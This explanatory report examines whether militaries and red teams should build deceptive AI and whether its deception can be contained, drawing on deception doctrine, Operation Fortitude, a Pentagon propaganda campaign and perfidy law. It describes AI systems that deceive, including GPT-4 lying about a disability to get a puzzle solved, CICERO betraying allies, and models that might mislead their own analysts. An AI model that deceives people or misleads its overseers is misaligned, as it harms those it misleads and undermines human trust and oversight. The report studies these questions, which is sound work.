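# Deceptive AI for military, intelligence and red-team use: whether to permit it and whether it can be contained

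## What sanctioned deceptive AI is, and who wants it

Sanctioned deceptive AI is AI built or instructed to deceive a stated target for a stated purpose, with the approval of a lawful authority. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and security testers have reasons to want it. In the simplest case, an intelligence agency asks an AI developer for a model that will lie convincingly to an adversary and nobody else.

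Most of the difficulty lies in the words "and to nobody else". Human deceivers already work under limits of this kind. The US Marine Corps may mislead an enemy but not the American public, Congress or the media, according to the Military.com report *After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine* (2024). An officer can deceive an enemy commander and brief a superior honestly on the same day. Whether a trained model can do the same is an empirical question, separate from whether anyone should build it. A government might have good reason to permit a system that it cannot fully contain, or to forbid one that it could easily contain.

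### Deception, lies and sanction

Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief in order to gain an outcome. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, has nearly the same definition. *Military Deception* (2012), which sets out US joint doctrine, is more specific about the outcome. The deceiver misleads enemy decision makers so that they act, or fail to act, in a way that helps the mission, since a false belief is of little use to a commander unless it changes what the enemy does.

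*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets out the traditional definition of a lie: a statement that the speaker believes to be untrue, made to another person with the intention that they believe it. Deception is broader because it doesn't require a statement, an untruth or an addressee. However, it must succeed, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie.

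Decoys deceive without making a statement. A box that gives off the phone signals of soldiers who are somewhere else can lead an enemy to believe that a building is full. The encyclopedia's example of a misleading truth involves John, who asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers truthfully that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but she went on a date with him last night. The example of a lie comes from Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing this to be false. By bad luck the comrade is there, so the prisoner has lied without deceiving anyone about where the man is.

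These distinctions matter to anyone writing a rule or a test, because a ban on "lying AI" would miss a good deal of what armed forces are asking for. A model trained never to assert a falsehood could still deceive with decoys and misleading truths. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites experiments in which language models used careful phrasing to shift how readers interpreted legislation while staying literally accurate. On the traditional definition of lying, nobody can lie to a robot, or to an eavesdropper whom the speaker is not addressing. Fake radio chatter staged for an enemy listening post is therefore not a lie to the enemy, and neither is fooling the enemy's software.

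There is also the awkward matter of whether a model believes anything. Park, Goldstein, O'Gara and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, avoid it by looking only at behaviour: does the system regularly produce false beliefs in people, in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth? A later survey with the same main title, by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), turns this into a formal definition. At time *t* a signaller sends a signal *Y<sub>t</sub>*, and a receiver forms a belief *X<sub>t</sub>* and takes an action *A<sub>t</sub>*. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

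- *A<sub>t</sub>* benefits the signaller, or could;
- *A<sub>t</sub>* is a reasonable thing to do for someone who believes *X<sub>t</sub>*;
- *X<sub>t</sub>* departs from what the signaller itself believes.

The last condition refers to the signaller's belief, which brings back the notion the definition was meant to avoid. In practice, Chen and colleagues rely on observable evidence. A deceptive signal becomes more likely as its payoff rises, recurs in similar situations, and measurably changes what the receiver does. Hallucination, in which a model fabricates content through error, does not show this pattern.

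The puzzle about intent is less pressing with sanctioned deception, because people supply the intent and take responsibility for it. Deception is sanctioned only if the right authority has approved it for that purpose and against that target. If an officer takes a model approved for use against an enemy headquarters and uses it against a journalist, the deception is no longer sanctioned. The law of war also limits what the authority can approve. It permits tricks known as ruses but prohibits perfidy, which abuses the enemy's trust in legal protection.

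### Who wants it, and against whom

The decoy phone signals come from a real US Department of Defense call for proposals, which Military Times described in September 2026 in *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated personalities for decoy cellphones*. Mobile phones constantly emit metadata such as location and device identity, and an adversary who collects it can map a base or notice that a mission is coming. The Pentagon wants boxes, some the size of a Wi-Fi router and some the size of a puck, in which AI "personas" generate signals that mimic the daily routines of real people. Each box must weigh less than two pounds, last up to 36 hours on its battery, and run at least two personas, eventually four or more. It must at least defeat basic traffic analysis. The ultimate aim is to defeat behavioural tracking by advanced AI, so the immediate target of the deception is an enemy machine.

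In March 2026, NATO invited companies to propose AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) for what it calls cognitive warfare, according to Washington Technology's *NATO wants AI that can get in the enemy's head*. The agents are meant to weaken the cohesion of enemy forces, damage the credibility of their leaders and slow their decisions. The named targets include military commanders. NATO asked for human-led judgment rather than full autonomy, and for products it could field within 12 months of the pitch day. The request is for influence, which need not be deceptive, since an accurate leak can also ruin a general's credibility. But operators with such a tool seem unlikely to confine themselves to the truth.

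One of the clearest public examples of deceptive AI for intelligence work comes from the US Joint Special Operations Command. *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users* (The Intercept, 2024) describes the command's wish list, which included fabricated online people that neither humans nor social media algorithms could detect. Each would have photographs of identity-document quality and "selfie" videos with matching fake backgrounds. Troops would use them to gather information from public online forums. Biddle's *Pentagon Document* (2025) reports American interest in using machine learning for propaganda campaigns overseas. Both uses fit poorly with the phrase "to nobody else". The stated target may be one militant recruiter among several thousand users, but everyone else who reads the forum also encounters the fake person, as does the company that runs it.

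Red teams attack their own side's defences, with permission, to find weak points. They test people who have agreed to take part, and they test detectors, the tools developers use to try to catch models that are deceiving them. Testing a detector requires a deceptive model. Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model they have deliberately given a bad trait. Starace and colleagues compare the practice with virology, where nobody develops antiviral drugs without studying a virus.

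Testing carries risks too. Starace and colleagues propose four risk levels for deception research, based on what the work could enable rather than what the researcher intends. A trick that the experimenter immediately reveals to participants belongs at the lowest level, while a mechanism optimised to evade detection belongs at the highest. A demanding test of a detector may need such a mechanism.

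### Weights, prompts and training

A language model is a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple connected units. Its weights are the numbers that set the strength of those connections. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. Anyone who copies the trained weights has, for practical purposes, copied the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

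A developer can meet the agency's request in several ways. The easiest is a system prompt, which is text the operator places before the conversation to give the model a role, such as a disgruntled supply clerk who is willing to talk. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so once it is removed, the model has no instruction to play the clerk.

In fine-tuning, the developer trains a finished model further on additional data, such as several thousand dialogues in which a cover story holds up under questioning. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's own attempts, rewarding outputs that work and penalising those that do not. For a deceptive model, the reward could depend on whether a test subject believed the story. Both methods change the weights, so their effects are present in every copy of the model and remain after the operator deletes the prompt. The prompt,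 persona or setting in which the developer trained a behaviour is its training context, and much of the technical argument about sanctioned deception concerns how reliably the behaviour stays confined to that context.

That argument also relies on a distinction between capability, which is what a model can do when told to, and propensity, which is what it tends to do unasked. The capability to deceive is not scarce. Park and colleagues recount how GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, persuaded a human worker to solve an "I'm not a robot" puzzle for it by claiming to have a vision disability. Starace and colleagues cite a study in which Thilo Hagendorff found the ability to understand and induce deception in the most advanced language models of the time but not in earlier ones.

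So the agency may want a model that is more capable of deception, but it mainly wants one with a propensity to deceive in one setting and be honest in all others. Telling the model to lie and scoring the result reveals almost nothing about this propensity. The tester has to watch what the model does when nobody has mentioned lying.

The usual terms of AI safety do not settle whether such a model would be a good one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment as a propensity to use capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of the developer, the user or society. A model that lies only on command would therefore be well aligned with the agency, but not with the intentions of its target.

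### From hiding robots to learned deception

Military funders took an interest in deceptive machines well before language models could hold a conversation. Around 2010, the US Office of Naval Research funded work by the roboticists Alan Wagner and Ronald Arkin at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Their *Acting Deceptively*, published online in September 2010, starts with a valuable robot on a military base that attackers are about to overrun. The robot has to hide and leave a false trail. They wrote an algorithm for deciding when and how to deceive, and tested it on two small wheeled robots playing hide-and-seek. The hider knocked over markers on the way to one hiding place, then went to another. It fooled the seeker in 15 of 20 trials, and failed in the other five because it mishandled the markers.

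When Georgia Tech announced the work in *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior* (2010), Arkin encouraged discussion of what rules, if any, should constrain such systems. By 2012 his group had also built a robot that copied squirrels by patrolling empty caches to draw a rival away from the full ones, and he suggested that robots guarding ammunition might do the same. In Georgia Tech's *Squirrels and Birds Inspire Researchers to Create Deceptive Robots* (2012), he also warned of significant ethical concerns if the results should "leak outside the military domain".

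Arkin stated the worry most clearly six years later, in *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (Technology and Society, 2018). He took it as widely accepted that soldiers may deceive, and asked how anyone could ensure that robotic deception "is only used in the context it was designed for". He offered no answer, and noted that researchers in the field had no guidelines at all. The risk levels that Starace and colleagues proposed in 2026 are an attempt to provide some.

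Arkin's robots deceived because their makers had programmed them to. Heather Roff, then an analyst at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, pointed out in IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception* (2020) that a system can also learn to deceive because doing so helps it reach a goal, even if nobody intended it to. She distinguished this from cases where a person intends to deceive and uses AI as the tool. Roff added that a system can deceive by hiding or withholding information as well as by sending something false. Her military examples were robot swarms that learn to escape detection on a battlefield and cyber-defence agents that learn to send out misinformation.

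Park and colleagues collected examples of AI systems that learned to deceive in games. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, learned to feint by sending forces to places it was not going to attack. Meta trained its system CICERO to be largely honest in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances. But when playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England against any such invasion.

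Roff's distinction is useful, but a sanctioned system may well fall on both sides of it. Suppose an agency orders a deceptive negotiator, and the developer trains it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each opponent it misleads. People intended the deception, but the tactics emerged from training, and the official who signed the approval may never have imagined some of them. Approving a purpose and a target therefore does not by itself settle the method.

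### Two senses of containment

Arkin's question contains two problems, with different causes and remedies. One is keeping the deceptive behaviour inside its authorised context. Leakage occurs when behaviour trained for one context appears in others. For example, a model that has learned to lie to enemy officers might start to slant its reports to its own analysts. The model might also change more broadly. Researchers have found that training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can produce harmful behaviour in unrelated areas, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

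The other problem is keeping the system in authorised hands. If a thief copies the weights, or an ally passes them on, a model built to mislead enemy commanders could be used for fraud, even if it works as its makers intended. Making the model more honest with its owners would not help, because it would treat whoever holds the copy as its owner.

A system can be strong against one kind of leakage and weak against the other. If the Pentagon's puck-sized decoy can only imitate phones, it has little scope for leakage in the first sense, because it cannot mislead its own side in a briefing. But soldiers will carry it into places where they may drop it or be captured with it. A conversational model on a guarded server is harder to steal, but its own operators talk to it every day, which gives it more chances to mislead them.

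## How military deception works

Armed forces had to keep their deceptions from fooling their own side long before anyone trained a model to deceive, and they have written down much of their method. The U.S. Army's public field manual, *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), covers an operation from the first idea to the order that ends it. The Pentagon restricts access to the latest joint doctrine for all the U.S. services (2017), as the Federation of American Scientists noted when the Army released its manual.

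### Planning backwards from the enemy's action

An enemy commander sees something, draws a conclusion and acts on it. Deception planners work in the opposite order, which the Army calls "do-think-see". They decide what they want the commander to do, then what he would have to believe to do it, and then what to show him.

One of the manual's examples is an attack along a route called Axis Montana. The planners want the enemy to hold its armoured reserve somewhere harmless until 36 hours after the operation begins. Their target is whoever can order that reserve to move, and they study this person's habits, biases and favourite sources. They then choose a belief that would lead the target to keep the reserve in place, perhaps that the main attack will come from another direction.

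Planners create the belief with signals, such as dummy vehicles, radio traffic or a request to use an airfield. Each signal reaches the commander through a channel, which might be a reconnaissance aircraft, a spy or a newspaper. Analysts may delay it, summarise it or misread it. Planners have to estimate how long this will take, then add the time the commander needs to decide and his troops need to obey. They also look for anything real that would contradict the story. They can hide it, disable the channel that would carry it, or accept the risk.

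The last element is feedback. For each important signal, planners work out how the enemy commander would react if he believed it, which parts of that reaction their own side could detect, and who should watch for them. Their own commander uses this feedback to decide whether to continue, change or stop the deception.

A deception can fail at any of these points. The 2006 joint doctrine, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists six ways: the target may fail to receive the story, disbelieve it, be unable to act, hesitate, do something unforeseen, or discover the deception. Only two of the six depend mainly on how convincing the story is, so a more fluent liar would prevent only some of these failures. The Army also tells planners never to let an operation's success depend on the deception working.

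### Confusion and false certainty

Some deceptions work by making the enemy less certain. They give the enemy commander several plausible accounts of what is coming, so that he delays, spreads his forces thinly or does nothing. The Army calls these deceptions ambiguity-increasing and recommends them against indecisive commanders who avoid risk. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025), a report for the think tank New America, says Russia uses the method almost nightly in Ukraine, sending dozens of decoy drones to overload the air defences and obscure its real targets.

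An ambiguity-decreasing deception makes the target commander very sure of something false. It suits targets who are strong-minded and accept risk. It is harder to plan because the deceiver needs detailed knowledge of what the target already believes and how information reaches him. Ukraine tried this before its 2024 offensive into Russia's Kursk region by encouraging the belief that it could no longer attack on a large scale.

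The same equipment can increase or reduce ambiguity. The Pentagon's decoy phones could increase it by making every building on a base look occupied, or reduce it by making one empty building look like the headquarters.

### The maxims

The US Army's manual includes a set of maxims that began as a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) research project in 1981. The best known is Magruder's principle, which says that it is generally easier to reinforce a target's existing belief than to change it. In 1862, during the American Civil War, the Confederate general John Magruder had to slow George McClellan's much larger army on its way to Richmond. McClellan already overestimated the size of the enemy force, and Magruder encouraged that belief.

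Deception gets harder as the target gains more sources with which to check the real situation, but a false story becomes more believable as the deceiver controls more of those sources. This is called Jones's dilemma, after R. V. Jones, a British scientist who worked on wartime intelligence. It can put planners at odds with their own electronic warfare units, since jamming an enemy radio network may cut off the channel carrying the false story.

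Commercial satellites have made the dilemma worse for deceivers. Ryan and Singer note that anyone willing to pay can now buy high-quality imagery of most of the Earth's surface. A fake supply clerk generated by AI may persuasively describe a build-up of tanks, but the enemy can buy images of the area and see that no tanks are there.

Other maxims rely on the limits of human attention. In early 1942, the Germans jammed British radar at the same time every day until the operators blamed the interference on the weather. On 12 February, three German warships escaped from Brest under cover of the jamming. Egypt mobilised its reservists 23 times before it attacked Israel in 1973, by which time Israel took the warnings less seriously. It is less clear how well such tricks would work on software, which doesn't have the same limits of attention. Ryan and Singer expect deceivers to target the algorithms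 that support commanders as well as the commanders.

Surprise can also take several forms at once. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recordings of Ukrainian voices. Ukraine then attacked where the Russians did not expect it, using dozens of armed ground robots with drones overhead, a kind of force the Russians had never faced. The machines took a section of trench without any Ukrainian soldier crossing the front line.

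People also trust information more when they have had to work for it. Early in the Second World War, a German aircraft made a forced landing in Belgium. The officers aboard were carrying the real plans for attacking Belgium and Holland, which they tried and failed to burn. The Belgians assumed the plans were a plant, because they thought nobody could be so careless. A deceiver therefore does better to scatter fragments for enemy analysts to piece together than to hand over a complete false plan.

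The Army also advises planners to use as little falsehood as possible, because the enemy might check any false element. Planners are also told to save valuable assets such as double agents, who may be useless after one big lie.

This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. The Army acknowledges that the modern study of deception relies largely on case studies. Ryan and Singer quote a 2003 RAND report that found the literature on deception among animals richer and more rigorous than the literature on military deception. Case studies also favour successes, because historians rarely write about deceptions that failed because the enemy never noticed them.

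### Operation Fortitude

The most famous case is Fortitude South, part of the Allied deception plan for the invasion of France in 1944. It was meant to keep the German Fifteenth Army around the Pas de Calais, even after the Allies had begun landing in Normandy.

German forces would stay near Calais if the Germans believed that Normandy was a diversion and the main invasion would come at Calais. Hitler already thought Calais was the most likely landing site. It offered the shortest crossing and had good harbours nearby, and he had planned to use the same route to invade Britain. According to English Heritage's *D-Day's Bodyguard*, Allied deceivers by this stage of the war saw encouraging the enemy's expectations as the foundation of all deception operations.

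The central fiction was the First US Army Group, which MI5's *Agent GARBO* describes as 11 non-existent divisions, or 150,000 men. It appeared to be waiting in Kent and Essex, opposite Calais, while the real force gathered further west. The Allies named General George Patton, whom the Germans greatly respected, as its commander.

*Fortitude South*, by Major Richard Ricklefs, explains that the Germans had three main sources of intelligence on southern England: aerial reconnaissance, spies and intercepted radio signals. The Allies fed false information to all three. They built dummy tanks, landing craft and oil depots for the aircraft to photograph. For the radio listeners, signals units recorded the traffic of real exercises and wrote scripts for an imaginary army. Allied bombers also hit the Calais region harder than Normandy.

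One Allied deception needed very little falsehood. When the Allies sent home a sick prisoner, the German general Hans Kramer, they drove him through the real invasion force and told him he was near Dover. He could honestly report having seen a great army, with only its location wrong.

The spies were the strongest channel because Britain controlled all of them. According to The Cipher Brief's *Bodyguard of Lies*, Ultra, the intelligence the Allies obtained by breaking German codes, showed that no unidentified German agents were operating in the country. The Germans could check one agent's reports against another's and find that they agreed, but the same British organisation supervised both agents.

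The leading agent in this system was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom MI5, Britain's security service, codenamed Garbo. He and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented 27 sub-agents, among them a Venezuelan in Glasgow and an indiscreet American sergeant. They wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words. To build trust, they sometimes told the truth too late for it to be useful. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in 1942, Garbo posted an accurate report of a convoy leaving the Clyde, timing the letter to arrive after the troops had gone ashore. The Germans replied that they were sorry about the delay but that his reports were magnificent.

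Between January 1944 and the landings on 6 June, Garbo's network exchanged more than 500 radio messages with Madrid, which passed the reports on to Berlin. Most messages carried only fragments. Ultra gave the Allies a constant check on how well the Germans believed the story (Eisenhower Foundation, 2025). American codebreakers were also reading the dispatches of Japan's ambassador in Berlin. Hitler had told him that he expected a diversion in Normandy and a main landing at Calais.

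Some parts of the deception failed. German pilots recognised and avoided virtually all the fake airfields. On the night of the landings, a German naval commander in Normandy reported that some of the parachutists were straw dummies. The Allies intercepted his message at 00:18 and sent it on at 02:36, according to the log that Bletchley Park has published. The Germans kept believing the larger story despite these discoveries, probably because they had so many other reasons to believe it.

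Three days after the landings, Garbo sent his most important message. He reported that Patton's army had not moved and that the Normandy landings were meant to help the coming assault on Calais. By MI5's account, the Germans kept 19 infantry and two armoured divisions in the Pas de Calais throughout July and August, and Field Marshal von Rundstedt overruled a proposal from Rommel to send divisions to Normandy. In other accounts, these forces began to leave sooner. A report from Allied headquarters, which the Sons of Liberty Museum reproduces, dates the first division's departure to 25 July, seven weeks after the landings, while Ricklefs puts the first partial release on 28 July.

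It is harder to say how much of that delay Fortitude caused. The headquarters report cites interrogations in which senior Germans confirmed that the threat of a second landing had held the army in place. But HistoryNet questions the standard story, citing the historian Mary Kathryn Barbier's book *D-Day Deception*, which argues that other factors mattered at least as much and that the Allies could have won in Normandy without the deception. Magruder's principle also makes it hard to tell how much the deception achieved, because if the Germans already expected an attack at Calais, some of those divisions would have waited there anyway.

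### Protecting one's own side, and what it costs

A deception creates false information that the deceiver's own analysts may pick up. The U.S. Army tells planners to identify and isolate anything a deception generates, so that the staff do not pass it to their own commander as fact. The chief intelligence officer shares this duty. Each planned event also has a number, a time, a place and someone in charge, which at least gives the staff a list to check against. Planners must also keep false material out of public statements, because U.S. rules forbid deceiving the American public.

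Deception planners have to limit who knows the plan to prevent leaks, but tell enough people to keep other units' work from conflicting with it. They work in a closed area, and only a few people see the whole plan. Yet they have to coordinate with press officers, who might accidentally expose the story, and with units that deal with local civilians and need their trust. They also have to coordinate with psychological operations, whose messages the Army describes as generally truthful, because an audience that catches the sender lying will stop listening.

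Deception may also require a commander to take troops and equipment away from the real operation, because forces have few assets made specially for deception. Ryan and Singer see a "deception gap" between Western forces and those of China and Russia, which treat deception as central at every level of war. Chinese doctrine requires commanders to devise the deception plan personally instead of leaving it to specialist staff.

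Even MI5 did not always know which story it was supposed to tell. In 1943, Garbo's network presented the British 9th Armoured Division to the Germans as a likely assault force, and they took a strong interest in it. Harris later recorded that his office had done this without a directive. The Fortitude plans turned out not to include the division, so the network had to gradually drop it from its reports.

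The safeguards do not always protect friends. Ryan and Singer write that before the Kursk offensive, Ukraine reinforced the belief among its allies, as well as the Russians, that it was weak. Surprise may have justified this, but the allies were supplying the weapons and had their own plans to make. False stories can also cause confusion long after a war ends. In another part of the 1944 plan, the Allies pretended that they would invade the Balkans, and Ricklefs thinks this worked so well that historians still argue over whether Churchill really wanted to.

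### The Pentagon's campaign in the Philippines

In 2019, Mark Esper, then US secretary of defence, signed a secret order that gave competition with China and Russia the same priority as active combat. The order let commanders run psychological operations against those rivals without the State Department's agreement. Congress also explicitly authorised clandestine influence operations outside areas of active hostilities that year. *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), a Reuters investigation published by TimesLIVE, revealed the consequences.

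In spring 2020, Chinese officials were suggesting, without evidence, that an American had brought Covid-19 to Wuhan. China was also gaining goodwill by sending medical aid abroad. Jonathan Braga, the general in charge of US special operations forces in the Pacific, pressed for a response in Southeast Asia. At least six senior State Department officials objected that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear. Their opposition might have blocked the response before Esper's order, which allowed the Pentagon to override them.

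Soldiers and contractors at an air force base in Tampa, Florida, used fake social media accounts to pose as Filipinos. Reuters identified at least 300 of the accounts on X, almost all created in summer 2020 and centred on a slogan meaning "China is the virus". The posts attacked Chinese masks and test kits, and then the vaccine made by the Chinese company Sinovac. That vaccine reached the Philippines in March 2021 and was the main one available there for about a year.

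US Central Command ran its own version for Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East that exploited fears that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin. Sinovac denied using pork products, and many Islamic authorities held that a vaccine containing pork gelatin would be permissible anyway because it saved lives.

Facebook's staff easily spotted the fake accounts, and its executives warned the Pentagon in summer 2020. The military promised to stop spreading Covid-related propaganda, but the campaign went on. Early in 2021, Facebook took the matter to President Biden's new National Security Council, where a senior official was shocked to learn of it. By spring, the council had ordered an end to all anti-vaccine messaging. Some anti-vaccine posts still continued through April, and other deceptive messages about Covid went on into the summer, for reasons Reuters could not establish.

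It also could not establish how many people saw the posts, or whether anyone died because of them. In June 2021, only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated, against a government target of 70 million, and almost 24,000 had died of the virus. But Filipinos had other reasons to hesitate, including a scare over a dengue vaccine introduced in 2016 and a long-standing suspicion of China. The size of the harm is therefore unknown. It still seems fair to call the campaign harmful, since it set out to weaken confidence in the main vaccine available to Filipinos during a pandemic.

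The damage could also spread to other vaccines. Health experts pointed to Pakistan, where the CIA had used a fake hepatitis vaccination drive as cover in its hunt for Osama bin Laden. When the ruse came out, it provoked a backlash against an unrelated polio campaign, including attacks on health workers.

The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) describes the Pentagon's later partial admission to Manila. In a document dated 25 June 2024, the Pentagon acknowledged sending Filipinos messages that questioned Sinovac's safety and efficacy, and said it had stopped such messaging in August 2021. But a Pentagon spokesman said an initial review had found the US military "not responsible" for the posts Reuters had cited, and he declined to say whether contractors had run the accounts behind them. At a Philippine Senate inquiry, its chair,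 Imee Marcos, called the campaign "evil, wicked, dangerous, unethical".

An internal review begun in late 2021 found other social and political messaging that, a senior defence official told Reuters, was far from any acceptable military objective. The Pentagon's audit found that the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, had done too little to hide where the accounts came from, and that military leaders had too little control over their contractors. The Pentagon has since withdrawn parts of Esper's order. Commanders must now work closely with US diplomats, and the rules restrict operations aimed at whole populations. In February 2024, General Dynamics IT won a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services.

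The Army's deception manual did not govern this campaign, because psychological operations have their own rules. But the question it tells planners to ask first, what the target should do, would have been useful here too. One senior officer told Reuters, "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud." That goal doesn't specify any action the target should take after coming to think less of China. The obvious action for a Filipino who believed the posts was to refuse the vaccine, which did not help the United States.

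The manual would also have required the deception to target a named enemy decision maker, with further legal review before it deliberately targeted anyone else. The Philippines campaign targeted the public of a friendly country. It had approval, but Esper's order had removed the veto held by diplomats, the officials who had objected to the risk.

### What changes when the deceiver is a model

These rules were written when humans had to do the deceiving, so some limits could be taken for granted. One was scale. Garbo's 27 characters took years of work, and MI5 had to approve and prepare everything they reported. A language model could draft those 315 letters in an afternoon, and an operator can run many copies of it at once. Human approval then becomes the slowest step, and operators will be tempted to drop it.

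Characters that take little effort to create also weaken the case for saving deception assets until they matter most. Some reason to save them remains, because copies of one model tend to share habits of phrasing and behaviour, and a target who exposes one may learn to recognise the others. X concluded that the Philippine accounts belonged to a coordinated campaign partly from their patterns of activity. Fifty apparently independent sources are less of an answer to Jones's dilemma if the target can detect them all at once.

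The manual also assumes one central story, with a schedule of numbered events. A model in open conversation improvises, so each reply may be a new deception that nobody planned or logged. Two copies might tell incompatible stories to officers who share an office. The deceiver's own analysts might collect the model's claims from a public forum, with nothing on the schedule to warn them that the claims are false. However, a model needs to be given only the cover story, whereas Harris had to know a good deal about the real plans. An enemy who questions or captures the model cannot extract a plan that its operators never gave it.

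The last assumption is that a deception can be called off. The U.S. Army requires a termination plan that sets conditions for stopping and names a commander who can give the order. The reasons for stopping include a change of mission and a missed opportunity, but someone has to notice them, which is less likely when a system costs little to run and never asks for new instructions. Once someone gives the order, an operator can shut down a model on its own server much faster than the Pentagon stopped its campaign, but the order will have no effect on a copy that someone else holds.

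## Which deceptions the law allows, and who must approve them

The law of armed conflict allows most of the kinds of deception the Allies used in Operation Fortitude. Its main restriction protects the signals people use to claim safety, such as a white flag or a red cross. Soldiers who could not trust those signals would have a reason to fire on ambulances and people trying to surrender.

The most detailed rules are in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but lawyers generally accept that some form of its ban on perfidy binds every state as customary law. The protocol's rules on deception apply only in armed conflict, and they leave it to national law to specify which official must approve an operation.

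### The test for perfidy

Article 37 of the Protocol prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, part of an online reference work on international law in cyberspace, breaks the ban into four conditions. A deception is perfidious only if it meets all of them:

- It concerns a protection that the law of armed conflict itself gives to a person, object or activity. A purely moral claim to protection is not enough.
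- It invites the adversary to believe that he is entitled to this protection, or that he must grant it to someone else.
- The deceiver intends to betray that confidence.
- The adversary dies or suffers injury as a result or, on a broader view, becomes a captive.

Article 37 gives examples of deceptions that fighters may not use: pretending to surrender, to negotiate under a flag of truce, to be wounded or sick, to be a civilian, or to be a member of the United Nations or of a neutral state's forces.

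Because of the last condition, Article 37 does not prohibit a trick that only destroys property or one whose effects stay inside a computer network. Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers perfidy used to capture someone. The Protocol includes capture, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers it part of customary law, but the US Defense Department's manual prohibits perfidy only to kill or wound. A false surrender that hurts nobody also falls outside the ban, which is why *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* argues for outlawing the attempt as well. Under current law, whether a message counts as prohibited perfidy can depend on what happens after a model sends it, so nobody can determine this in advance just by reading the text.

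The same article expressly permits ruses, which are acts meant to mislead an adversary or make him act recklessly. A ruse must not break any other rule of armed conflict or exploit the adversary's trust in legal protection. The article lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples.

### Emblems, flags and uniforms

Articles 38 and 39 add rules about particular signs. Most of them apply even if the deception harms nobody.

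| What the deceiver uses | When the Protocol forbids it |
|---|---|
| The red cross, red crescent or another sign that the Geneva Conventions provide for | Any improper use |
| The flag of truce, the emblem of cultural property or another recognised protective sign | Any deliberate misuse |
| The United Nations emblem | Any use the UN has not authorised |
| A neutral state's flag, military emblem, insignia or uniform | Any use in an armed conflict |
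| The enemy's flag, military emblem, insignia or uniform | Use during an attack, or to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations |

Improper use of a sign means any use other than its intended one. Perfidious use of the red cross is also a war crime, according to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. Article 39 does not change the existing law on espionage or on flags at sea. That exception does not extend to Article 38, so it does not permit a spy to wear a red cross.

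### Four AI deceptions

An AI that transmits fake radio traffic for an imaginary brigade is running a **decoy radio network**, which is a ruse. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 15* considers a close equivalent, in which one state builds fake military networks and the other state's hackers waste time breaking into one layer after another. This is lawful because the law would not protect those networks even if they were real. The radio decoy would not be lawful if the imaginary brigade included vehicles that identified themselves by radio as ambulances.

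Where an army puts its decoys also matters. As Eric Jensen and Summer Crockett point out in *"Deepfakes" and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, US Military Academy, 2020), the Protocol requires constant care to spare civilians. A box of simulated phones that makes an inhabited block of flats look like a headquarters could draw fire onto the residents.

Using a **synthetic voice of an enemy officer** to send his battalion to the wrong bridge is also a ruse. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, lists "bogus orders purporting to have been issued by the enemy commander" among permitted ruses, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *The new era of disinformation wars*. Jensen and Crockett reach the same conclusion about a deepfake of a commander.

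There is some doubt, however, about what counts as the enemy's "emblems of nationality". A narrow reading covers only physical things that people can see, such as flags and uniforms. It excludes codes and passwords, partly because armed forces should expect the enemy to use them. A broader reading includes symbols on a screen that identify one side's forces. A voice alone seems to be allowed on either reading, but a video of the officer in uniform is less clearly so.

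A **chatbot posing as a Red Cross worker** is much harder to defend. If it persuaded an enemy medic to bring wounded men to a crossroads where soldiers were waiting to kill the medic, that would very likely be perfidy. It would more probably be used to ask a soldier where his unit is, which by itself injures nobody. If an artillery strike then killed soldiers in that unit, lawyers could argue about whether the chatbot caused the deaths.

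Article 38 does not require harm, but its drafters had painted and sewn emblems in mind, and it is less clear whether it covers online impersonation. In the toolkit's scenario, a state hacks an ICRC phone app called "e-Red Cross" and tells civilians that the organisation will hand out aid beside a bridge. The crowd stops enemy reinforcements from crossing. The toolkit concludes that this isn't perfidy, since the operation deceived civilians and not the adversary, but that it arguably breaks the rule on emblems because the words "Red Cross" are separately protected by law. The operation would probably also breach Article 51, which forbids using civilians' movements to impede military operations.

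Jensen and Crockett give the example of a false surrender message. A commander under heavy attack receives a fake video in which his chief of defence staff announces that the enemy has surrendered and orders him to stand down. The enemy soldiers then walk into the city and open fire. This is perfidy, because the attack works only if the victims obey the law on surrender. The attack may also breach the duty of constant care, because civilians who have come out to celebrate are in the line of fire.

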